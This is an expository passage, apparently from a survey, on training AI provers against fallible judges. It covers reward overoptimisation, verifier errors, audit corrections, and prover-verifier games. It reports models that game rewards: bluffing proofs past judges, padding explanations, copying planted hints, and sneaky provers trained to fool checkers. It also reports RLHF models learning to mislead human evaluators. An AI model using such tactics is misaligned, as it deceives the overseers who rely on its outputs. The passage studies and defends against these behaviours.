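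We can see the difference by replacing the judge in the example with one that makes only random errors. This judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 6.1% of flawed ones, whatever kind they are. Before training, the two judges have the same true and false acceptance rates. With the random judge, the correct share is 99.5% at *β* = 8 and practically 100% at *β* = 60, where it had fallen to 50% with the original judge. The random judge's acceptance rate levels off at 90%, below the 94% that the original judge reached by approving mostly bluffs.

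Random errors slow the rise in the share of correct proofs but don't change where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". With two kinds of output, the odds of a correct proof (correct share divided by flawed share) grow by a factor of exp(*β*(*t* − *f*)). Raising the correct share from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds by 36, which requires *β* = 3.6 with a perfect judge and twice that when *t* − *f* is 0.5.

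Their own analysis shows that the slogan holds only if training can go on for longer. If a fixed KL penalty keeps the prover near the original model, *β* is also fixed, and random errors leave the correct share permanently below what a perfect judge would achieve. At *β* = 4, a perfect judge would bring the correct share to 93%, while a judge with random errors and *t* − *f* = 0.5 would bring it to 65%.

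Systematic rejections of correct proofs are usually less harmful than systematic acceptances of flawed ones. If a judge always fails proofs by contradiction, the prover loses reward for them, learns to write direct proofs, and then gets accurate feedback again. Egashira and colleagues call this outcome "delay" and saw it in controlled training on arithmetic. It requires the prover to have another way to write the proof, and sometimes the prover may only be able to find an argument by contradiction.

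Egashira and colleagues distinguish two worse outcomes, both caused by systematic false acceptance. In a plateau, the model learns a trick that earns full reward without interfering with correct work. Soon nearly every output scores 1, so no output has an advantage over any other and learning stops. In a collapse, the trick conflicts with correct work, so rewarding it makes the model unlearn what it could do. We can't predict from the model described above which outcome a given judge will produce, and they conclude that average error rates from before training don't predict it either.

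A judge's errors on proofs can be random even if it always returns the same verdict on the same text. If the errors follow no pattern the prover can learn, they should act much like noise. But a model judge's mistakes do seem to follow patterns. Naik and colleagues found judges approving proofs after filling in the missing justification themselves, and a prover could plausibly learn to write proofs that trigger this mistake.

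### Overoptimisation before proof training

AI researchers have seen the rise and fall in the table before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Overoptimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

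Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in chatbots. Developers at the time often trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to score well on it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and his colleagues wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, optimised chatbots against these imitations, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

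The true score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and the one it started as. With reinforcement learning, the true score, counted from zero at the start, followed

*d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and is back to zero at exp(*a*/*b*), about 2.7 times as far out. If the formula held that far, a developer who went nearly three times past the best stopping point would have lost everything that training had gained.

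Larger imitations had a smaller *b*, so the peak came later and higher. The chatbot's size had less effect than one might expect. Chatbots of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty behaved like stopping early, in that it didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. This fits the formula behind the worked example, in which the penalty weight determines which row of the table applies but doesn't change the values in the rows.

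They also separated the effect of noise from the effect of a flawed measure. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed, some of the proxy's improvement comes from selecting answers with favourable noise. With equal variances, the true score improves half as fast as the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise couldn't explain the fall they saw. They attributed it mainly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range the reward model had learned to judge. This distinction is close to the one between random and systematic errors, although their reward models gave continuous scores rather than accepting or rejecting answers.

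*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so the pattern isn't specific to one way of training. But Gao and colleagues used a larger model's opinion as the "truth" in the original work, so their results only show how optimisation separates a small model's preferences from those of the larger model it imitates. They also expected their results to miss deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because the chatbots of 2022 weren't capable enough for it.

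### When the judge likes both equally

The exponential formula lets training adjust each kind's share separately. A real prover can't do that, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs, so making one more likely also changes the probability of others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on an automatic checker's verdicts) takes this into account. The analysis assumes that the judge never changes and accepts every correct output, along with some incorrect ones. It also idealises training as always moving in the exact direction that increases acceptance fastest.

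This judge accepts all correct proofs, so it never prefers a bluff to a correct proof. Under the exponential formula, the correct share would therefore never fall, but the theorems show that it can. The worked example's condition, that harm on a solvable problem requires a bluff the judge prefers, thus holds for that model but not for every prover.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are bluffs. The share of correct proofs is then *p*(1 − *q*). More acceptance increases it and more bluffing among accepted outputs decreases it, so the correct share falls when

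*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*).

If *p* is 80% and *q* is 30%, 56.0% of outputs are correct. If both rise by one percentage point, the correct share falls to 55.9% even though the judge accepts more outputs. The paper proves that acceptance rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

But why would *q* rise at all, if the judge pays the same for a proof and a bluff? One cause is that common outputs get more reinforcement. Take a minimal prover with one adjustable number for each of three outputs: a proof, a bluff and an attempt that the judge rejects. In this case log(bluff share / proof share) grows at the rate

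(1 − *p*) × (bluff share − proof share).

Training a prover on a judge's approval widens the lead of whichever accepted output is already more common. Rad and colleagues find something similar in GRPO, where the most common of several correct ways to solve a problem eventually replaces the rest. They apply this to correct solutions, but GRPO's training signal contains only scores, not whether a solution is correct. If a judge always accepts both a proof and a bluff, the same argument suggests that GRPO would converge on whichever the prover wrote more often before training.

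The other cause is what the paper calls correctness-to-hack leakage. Sometimes the change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also makes bluffs more likely than correct outputs. For instance, a prover might learn to end every attempt with a confident conclusion instead of trailing off, which would help it turn in finished proofs but could help its bluffs even more. Leakage can also be negative. It then works against bluffing and may outweigh the pull of the more common output. By the theorem, *q* grows exactly when the two effects have a positive sum. This condition applies only to the prover's current state, so bluffing can grow for part of training and shrink later.

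Real proof judges reject some correct proofs, so training for their approval makes those proofs less likely too. The condition for the correct share to grow still applies among accepted outputs, but limiting bluffs no longer guarantees that the overall share of correct proofs rises.

### What the verdicts leave out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves three limits on what a developer can guarantee from a complete record of training, with every problem, proof, verdict, parameter value and update.

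The proofs rest on comparing two worlds with the same judge, one in which every accepted output is correct and another in which some are bluffs. Training responds only to the verdicts, which are identical in both worlds, so the records are identical too. An alarm that relies on the record alone therefore goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Even if we know that some accepted outputs are bluffs, we can't tell from the record which ones they are. If we divide the accepted outputs into correct proofs and bluffs and then swap the labels, the record stays the same, so any guess about a particular output that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other. For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only the record is guaranteed to work under both labellings, because a change that removes bluffs without losing correct proofs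 under one removes correct proofs under the other.

These are worst-case results, and for mathematics the worst case is much too pessimistic. The record contains the full text of the proofs, and a mathematician who reads them can rule out most of the labellings that the theorem allows, such as any that call Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes a bluff. But the theorems show that this knowledge can't come from the verdicts, so more training data from the same judge, or better statistics on its scores, can't replace someone or something that knows mathematics independently.

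The KL penalty falls under the same limit, because it depends on the prover and the original model but not on which proofs are correct. It does bound how much bluffing can increase. For a prover that starts as the original model, the paper's bounds, rewritten in terms of *β*, imply that the share of bluffs can change by at most

√(*β* × (1 − initial acceptance rate) / 2).

In the worked example, the initial acceptance rate is 0.23. For the bound to limit the change to 10 percentage points, *β* would have to be about 0.026, and at that value the correct share rises only from 20% to about 20.3%. At *β* = 8 the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the change at all. The true increase may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound is useful only when the prover has hardly learned anything.

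### What audits can and cannot repair

The verdicts lack information about correctness, and the obvious remedy is to add it through audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an audit determines whether one accepted output is correct, for example by having an expert read a proof.

Lowering the probability of the bluffs that audits find can backfire, because shared parameters may make correct proofs less likely too. The paper's correction first removes the part of the update that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Total acceptance is then unaffected, and since every accepted output is either a correct proof or a bluff, any probability the correction takes from bluffs goes to correct proofs.

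The main theorem shows that a strong enough correction lowers the share of bluffs and raises the share of correct proofs at the same time. It also gives an upper bound on *q* during training, provided the correction stays strong enough. The bound has two parts. One comes from the initial level of bluffing and shrinks exponentially. The other comes from the continuing pressure from the judge, and it shrinks as the correction gets stronger but doesn't disappear while the pressure lasts.

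As stated, the theorem requires audits to cover every bluff the prover might write, which is unrealistic for proofs. Partial audits can also work. If auditors check each accepted output with a known probability and weight each bluff they find by one over that probability, the estimated correction is right on average. For example, an auditor who checks one in four accepted proofs counts each bluff they find four times. In the paper's small language-model experiment, auditing at that rate kept most of the benefit.

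The correction from auditing works only on average, which is a practical problem when bluffs are rare. At the start of the worked example, persuasive bluffs make up 1% of outputs. If the prover writes 200 proofs and auditors check a quarter of the accepted ones, there is a 62% chance that they see no persuasive bluffs. By *β* = 8 that chance falls to 4%, but persuasive bluffs are then seven times as common. Auditing fewer proofs saves money but makes each correction noisier, so a single update can go in the wrong direction.

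Every accepted output must also have a chance of being selected for audit. If auditors never check proofs over 50 pages, the guarantee doesn't cover bluffs of that length. The correction may also weaken or reverse as the prover changes, so audits from early in training can become unreliable later.

This method works less well on problems the prover can't solve. The theorem assumes that both correct proofs and bluffs have some probability. If training used only such problems, every accepted output would be a bluff, so a correction designed to leave the growth of acceptance alone couldn't slow the growth of bluffing. This follows from the paper's equations, though the paper doesn't discuss the case. In a mixed pool of problems, the correction could still shift probability from bluffs on hard problems to proofs on easier ones. To reduce bluffing on the hard problems, a developer would have to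 accept a falling acceptance rate on them, which a plain penalty on audited bluffs allows.

The guarantee also does not cover audits with systematic errors. If experts reliably miss one kind of flaw, they label those bluffs as correct, and the correction does not penalise them. Training would then favour bluffs that get past both the judge and the auditor. This is still an improvement if experts miss much less than the judge does, but the result depends on how well auditors can check proofs that training has selected for being hard to fault.

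## Training experiments that score truth beside the judge's verdict

According to the theory, a judge can accept increasingly many outputs while fewer of them are correct. To test this, an experimenter needs two scores for the same outputs. The judge's score is the reward. The other score plays no part in training and measures correctness as accurately as possible.

Very little of this evidence comes from proof training. QED-Nano trained a prover on a fallible judge's scores, but measured its progress mostly with grades from a second fallible model. More direct measurements of the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth come from experiments in which models were trained to replace digits, explain access decisions, write programs or answer questions about a text.

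### A prover trained on a model's grades

QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate proofs by the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained on scores from its judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Qu and colleagues tested it on two sets of proof problems, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, and on a third set that has an answer key. The test scores are percentages.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (answers only) |
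|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on the judge's scores | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

In a representative run, the training reward and the grades on both proof benchmarks rose together, as we would expect if the model was learning to write better proofs. In the final recipe, though, training on the judge's scores clearly improved only the ProofBench grade, which rose by 11.6 points. The change on IMO-ProofBench was smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

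The last column is the best evidence that the model learned some mathematics. Accuracy on final answers rose by 10 points, even though this stage of training used proof problems. Those answers were checked against an answer key, so a model that had only learned to persuade GPT-OSS-20B shouldn't have scored higher. The gain doesn't establish that the proofs were valid, since models often reach a right answer by a bad argument. The proof grades are also less independent than they look, because Gemini 3 Pro had written the marking schemes that the training judge followed.

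Before choosing GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, Qu and colleagues tested it on 438 solutions that people had graded. They compared how far each solution's score lay above or below the average for its problem, since leniency that applies equally to every proof has no effect in GRPO. With the strictest of the five prompts they tried, the judge was off by an average of 1.21 points out of 7. That average doesn't show whether the errors are harmless noise or a pattern that a prover can exploit.

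Some of the team's other choices also affect how much bluffing we should expect. They used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the prover close to the starting model. To save computing power, they also removed problems that the starting model had never solved successfully. According to the theory, bluffing is most rewarding on those problems, so the filter probably reduced bluffing. But GPT-OSS-20B judged success, so a problem stayed in even if its only "successful" attempts were bluffs that the judge had missed.

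An experienced evaluator from the team then graded proofs by hand on 14 problems. QED-Nano wrote some of the proofs alone and others inside a scaffold, a program that had it write several proofs, assess them and improve the best ones. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades, which were sometimes a little high. On one problem, QED-Nano missed some solutions, and Gemini gave it 6 points where the evaluator gave 4.

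The one large disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini gave the scaffold's proof the full 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof turns the figure into a long calculation in which one symbol changes meaning partway through and a later formula is wrong. It also skips major steps, at one point with the words "a straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that". The proof is a bluff, though Qu and colleagues don't regard it as deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem.

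Another of the scaffold's proofs contains a neater bluff. The argument depends on arctanh being convex (curving upwards) between −1 and 1, which would follow if its second derivative were positive there. The second derivative is 2*x*/(1 − *x*²)², which is negative when *x* is negative. The proof instead presents the first derivative, 1/(1 − *x*²), which is positive throughout, as the second. The evaluator gave this proof 0, called the move "quite sneaky" and remarked that the verifier had apparently missed it. The verifier was probably the scaffold's own checking step, because the only large disagreement with Gemini was over the olympiad problem.

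The hand grading wasn't always independent of the model judge. One geometry proof looked correct but was so long and complicated that the evaluator trusted the judge and gave it full marks. Proofs that are hard to read can therefore make the measurement of truth less reliable, as well as the judge's verdict.

The evaluator gave seven of the scaffold's 14 proofs 5 points or fewer, and Gemini gave at least one of those seven full marks. Seven proofs are far too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. The evaluator was also checking Gemini's grades, while the prover had trained against GPT-OSS-20B, and a bluff that exploits a weakness of one model may not fool the other. Qu and colleagues report no clear evidence of reward hacking. This is therefore some reassurance about the finished proofs, but it doesn't show how far the training judge's scores had drifted from the truth.

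Imitation training, like training on a judge's scores, can produce text that merely looks like a proof. After the imitation stage, the model often copied the superficial form of long proofs, repeating itself or rambling until it reached its length limit, especially when its attempt was failing. Training on the judge's scores shortened its output again.

### Using Lean to label informal steps

A better experiment would need a measure of correctness that is practical for thousands of informal proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) built one with Lean. It had Claude models write each step of an informal proof next to a Lean version of the same step, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then checked the steps in order. Informal steps before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect".

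The models always had to attempt a full proof, and nobody asked them to make mistakes, so the errors are natural. The team removed failed proofs in which the model acknowledged the error in the failing step. Nearly all the remaining failures are bluffs by the broad definition, and their most common error is an unjustified assumption. The final collection has 6,370 correct proofs and 4,264 incorrect ones, with about 152,000 labelled steps.

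A Lean step can fail because of its syntax even when the mathematics is correct, so a second model sorted the failures, and the team discarded those it attributed to the formal code. To test the labels, the team had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs taken before this filtering, without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Even in the two largest classes of error that survived the filter, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. If Claude Opus 5 is a reliable auditor, the "correct" labels are therefore much more trustworthy than the "incorrect" ones. When training a prover, systematically rejecting sound work usually does less harm than systematically accepting flawed work.

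After training on the Lean labels, a 4-billion-parameter judge labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on an older set of human labels reached 60.3%. The Lean-trained judge did worse than the human-trained one on a benchmark of short solutions but better on three other outside benchmarks.

Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and flawed proofs) was 66.4% on human-graded olympiad proofs, where guessing would give 50%. This means its acceptance rate was roughly 33 percentage points higher for correct proofs than for flawed ones. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random pick.

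Such a judge would suit an experiment on weak oversight, because a strong prover would have many opportunities to mislead it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their judges to train provers but leave that to future work. Their accuracy figures therefore measure the judge's performance on proofs that nobody had optimised to fool it.

Lean's verdict isn't automatically a safe reward either. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat team (2026) added checks to catch formal proofs that passed Lean by changing the theorem or adding their own axioms.

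### A planted shortcut

The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses a task whose right answer a program can compute, so correctness doesn't have to be estimated. The model has to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the judge reads only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt also contains a hint with the wrong digits at the start and the right ones at the end, so copying it earns the full reward.

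The model, Qwen2-0.5B, has half a billion parameters. Before the main training, it learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% answers that fool the judge and 40% answers that the judge rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The judge rewards correct and copied answers equally, but copying is presumably easier for a small model to learn than applying the rules, so training favoured copying. Adding the audit correction reversed the result. Of the final answers, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when one in four was.

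The figures are averages over five runs, and the effect is too large to be chance. But the experimenters put the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it beforehand. The experiment therefore confirms that the acceptance rate can rise while correctness almost disappears, but it doesn't show how often this happens without a planted shortcut.

In a simpler simulation in the same paper, the effect of training depended on what share of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start. At 10%, training improved correctness throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning. The exact thresholds are specific to the simulation, but they suggest that a developer should measure how often the untrained model fools the judge.

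### Scoring explanations exactly

In the digit task, the model's answer is either right or wrong. A proof is closer to an explanation, since its reasons have to be right as well as its conclusion. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a kind of explanation that a program can score exactly.

The paper uses rules that decide whether an AI agent may perform an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have 124,416 combinations of values, few enough for a program to work out which features settle each decision. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. Its true score, which the paper calls faithfulness, is high if it names the features that matter and few others.

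The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against several flawed substitutes, recording the exact score throughout. The model started at 0.731. The table gives its final exact score on rules it hadn't trained on. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| What the reward checked | Final true score |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
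| The exact score, using an outdated version of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The exact score, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.865 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the explanation named the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Whether the named features were enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last reward has an obvious weakness, because naming every feature is always enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough. In the first of the two runs, this reward ended at 0.940 on the new rules, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted the padding before that run, and a second reward that also ignored extra features led to padding too.

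A marking scheme for proofs could have the same weakness if it awarded points for intermediate results without deducting any for irrelevant or false ones. A prover could then list every result that might be on the scheme.

Rewarding only the decision failed in another way. Every explanation the model wrote already contained the right decision, so nearly all of them scored 1, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Egashira and colleagues describe this same plateau. Training a model on only the final answers to math problems has a similar limit, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning and stops being informative once the answers are right.

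Training on the exact score raised faithfulness by an average of 0.140, while the two runs with the most harmful reward lowered it by an average of 0.078. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the difference between the two final scores, which is 0.218. Nearly two thirds of this damage is lost improvement, which measuring only the decline from the starting point would miss.

The third row of the table is only weak evidence that a model can judge proofs well. With a Claude Haiku model as the judge, the final score was 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 for the exact reward. But the judge only had to read an explanation and list the features it cited, and the program then worked out whether those were the right features. A proof judge has to decide whether the reasoning is sound, which this judge did not have to do. The result also comes from a single run.

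The size of the damage didn't replicate. The team repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, using two models and a range of settings. The damage was positive in all ten runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half the original 0.218. In three runs, it was within two standard errors of zero. The team tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

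One of their predictions did hold. The damage was only 0.017 with a poorly prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini, but rose to 0.087 when the same model started training with better explanations. Perhaps a model needs some competence before it can exploit a judge's weakness. If so, small provers could make a judge look safer than it would be with strong ones, though a comparison within one model is weak evidence for that.

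The team also tried the padding model on real access policies, where it got a higher score than every other version on the usual summary measure. Real policies have few features, and naming nearly all of them happened to score well. The padding was visible only in the separate figures for precision (the share of named features that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features that were named). Experimenters can therefore miss a learned fault if they reduce even an exact measure to a single number.

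### Random noise and systematic error

Other experiments suggest that judges can make many mistakes without doing much harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models with rewards that were wrong at chosen rates and measured progress with unit tests, which automatically check a program's behaviour. The table shows runs in which the two error rates were equal. The middle column is the gap between the true and false acceptance rates, which determines the direction of learning in the two-kind model.

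| Error rate on both correct and incorrect programs | Gap between acceptance rates | Best unit-test score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 points | 0.892 |
| 15% | 70 points | 0.899 |
| 30% | 40 points | 0.869 |
| 40% | 20 points | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 points | 0.781 |

At a 50% error rate, the judge's verdicts carry no information about correctness, so the score of 0.781 is roughly what the model achieves without learning from them. Compared with that baseline, a judge that was wrong 40% of the time still produced more than half the improvement of a judge that was wrong 5% of the time. This agrees well with the theory, in which random errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as the gap is positive.

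These are the best scores from single training runs, except the last, which averages two records. Using the best score also makes the noisy judges look better than they would in practice, because a developer with only a noisy judge wouldn't have the true scores needed to stop training at the best moment.

It is less clear which kind of random error is worse. The best score was 0.878 when the judge accepted half of the incorrect programs and rejected 5% of the correct ones, and 0.896 when the two rates were swapped. Plesner and colleagues warn that differences like this don't show that one kind of error is generally worse, partly because swapping the rates can also change the judge's overall accuracy. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on school word problems and found that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting incorrect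 ones.

These results are consistent with those of Egashira and colleagues, whose arithmetic experiments had outcomes ranging from delay to collapse, because the errors in those experiments were systematic. A model can learn to produce whatever a systematic error rewards, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

A developer needs some reason to think that the judge's errors are random before relying on noise tolerance. Naik and colleagues found that proof judges make recurring mistakes, which suggests that their errors are not random.

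Even random noise can do more harm when it affects the details of an explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the judge misread each of the ten features with a fixed probability. The final true score was 0.821 with a 5% error rate, but with a 15% rate it was 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, both below the starting score. At 15% per feature, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. A judge that checks a proof line by line could have the same problem, because a low error rate per line adds up over a long proof.

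With a less stable version of the training method, the same 15% noise lowered the true score to 0.083. The amount of noise a developer can tolerate therefore depends on the training method as well as the judge.

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for something that predicts damage better than an error rate. Their main measure is selection error, the probability that the judge prefers the worse of two explanations. An accurate ranking matters more than accurate scores because GRPO compares outputs for the same problem, which may be why the outdated rules in their experiment did little harm. In the original experiment, they fitted

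damage ≈ *k* × selection error × share of training steps that taught the model something,

where *k* was 1.81 for judges that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for judges that scored them too low. So for the same amount of misranking, generous judges did more than twice as much damage as harsh ones. In the replication both constants were less than a third as large, though *k* was again higher for generous judges. The formula is therefore useful for ranking judges by risk, but not for forecasting how much a particular judge will cost.

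Selection error is an attractive measure for proofs because researchers can calculate it before training, using pairs of proofs of known quality. Choosing the pairs is difficult, however. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test set, so they had thought of that exploit in advance. To test a proof judge this way, researchers would have to anticipate the bluffs that training will find, or collect them from an earlier training run against a similar judge.

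### When the judges are people

All of these judges were programs or models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how training a model affects human judgement of its answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval or on a reward that stands in for it. The researchers gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known truth. The model answered questions about a long text in one task and wrote programs in the other.

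Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming tasks. In the theory's terms, it rose because the mix of wrong answers shifted toward ones that were harder to recognise as wrong, not because people became less careful.

This comes closer to the original worry about oversight than any experiment with a model judge, because the models misled the kind of overseers that such training is supposed to serve. However, these people were weak judges by design, since they had only a few minutes to check an answer about a long text. A mathematician who can spend a week on a proof is in a better position, at least if there aren't hundreds of other proofs to check.

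Critics later argued that faults in the experimental setup undercut the study's claim that misleading behaviour emerges naturally from ordinary training. The study's finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models is a measurement, and it can stand even if the training was unrealistic. The criticism mainly affects the much stronger claim that a developer who follows normal practice should expect the same result, because that claim depends on a sound training setup.

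If the critics are right, the study has the same limitation as the digit experiment. Both would show that a model can learn to exploit its judge when conditions favour it, but not how common those conditions are. For proofs, we can't learn this from QED-Nano's 14 hand-graded problems either, because the grading compared finished systems and so can't show whether bluffing increased during training.

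## Prover-verifier games and debate as protocols for weak judges

In the training experiments above, the judge never changed and assessed each output without help. In a prover-verifier game, the judge is trained too, on flawed work that a prover wrote to fool it. In a debate, a second model helps the judge by attacking the prover's argument. The theory behind both protocols applies to any argument that can be split into checkable steps, including a proof, but almost all the experiments described here used questions with short answers.

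### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier (here, the judge) questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. A protocol is complete if an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. It is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability.

These properties resemble a high true acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate, but soundness covers every strategy a prover could use, while a false acceptance rate is an average over a particular set of proofs. The judge in the worked example above had a low false acceptance rate but very poor soundness from the start, because it accepted nearly all persuasive bluffs. Training gradually moves the prover toward whatever the judge accepts most readily, so a protocol should be tested against the best dishonest prover.

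For some claims, a judge can get soundness with little computation by choosing checks at random. Suppose a prover claims that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. The judge picks a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, this check detects the error at least half the time, however the prover chose *C*, because the prover committed to it before the judge picked *x*. Five such checks all miss the error at most about 3% of the time.

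People make mistakes, though, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for this. In an example with assumed error rates, a person who runs five random checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. For a person who spends the same effort multiplying the matrices directly, the bounds are 6.2% and 93.8%. Each extra check makes a person less likely to accept a wrong product but more likely to reject a correct one.

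Informal proofs rarely allow a check as good as this. Suppose a theorem depends on all 1,024 lemmas in its proof, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one lemma at random finds the false one with probability 1/1,024. To find it with 95% probability, the judge has to check 95% of the lemmas, almost the whole proof.

### A game with a sneaky prover

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment from Leike's talk, in which his team at OpenAI trained a prover to write solutions that a much smaller judge could check. The team used models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with numerical answers, so the results concern short answers. In the main experiment, the judge's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

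One model played either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In both roles it earned reward for solutions that convinced the judge, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

1. The team trained a fresh copy of the judge to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixed solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
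2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover against this judge, on a separate set of problems, assigning the roles at random.
3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then went into the judge's training data for the next round.

The reward that worked best put convincingness ahead of correctness. For each batch of solutions to a problem, the team subtracted the judge's average score from each solution's score. A helpful solution that scored above average earned the difference if it was correct and lost the same amount if it was wrong. Any solution at or below the average got −1, correct or not. Suppose four helpful solutions score 2 above, 1 above, 1 below and 2 below the average, and only the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1, so the third solution gets the same reward as the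 wrong ones because it failed to convince the judge. The sneaky role uses the same rule with correct and wrong swapped.

A more obvious reward, which gave a solution the judge's score if the solution suited the role and a fixed penalty otherwise, did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles under this reward. Throughout this training, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, so a judge could score well by recognising the style without learning much about correctness.

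They also proved a theorem about an idealised game in which the judge commits to its verdicts and the provers then respond as well as they can. An equilibrium exists exactly when the judge and the helpful prover achieve perfect completeness and soundness. But the proof lets a prover be any function from problems to solutions, while real models can represent only some of these functions, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

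OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's solutions changed between rounds in one example. In the problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set up every step correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was all correct, but it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3 and concluded that the father was 75. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking the arithmetic, but has to go back to the problem to catch the second.

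### What the game achieved, and what it cost

The team tested judges from different rounds by training new sneaky provers against them. Attacks generally took longer to succeed against judges from later rounds. With a judge a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Judges a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until round 4. These results are much better evidence of soundness than an error rate on ordinary solutions, because the team searched for the judges' weaknesses. The search was still limited, and Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a judge against every possible sneaky prover.

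When the judge was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A judge as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the judge's mistakes. The team couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either problem.

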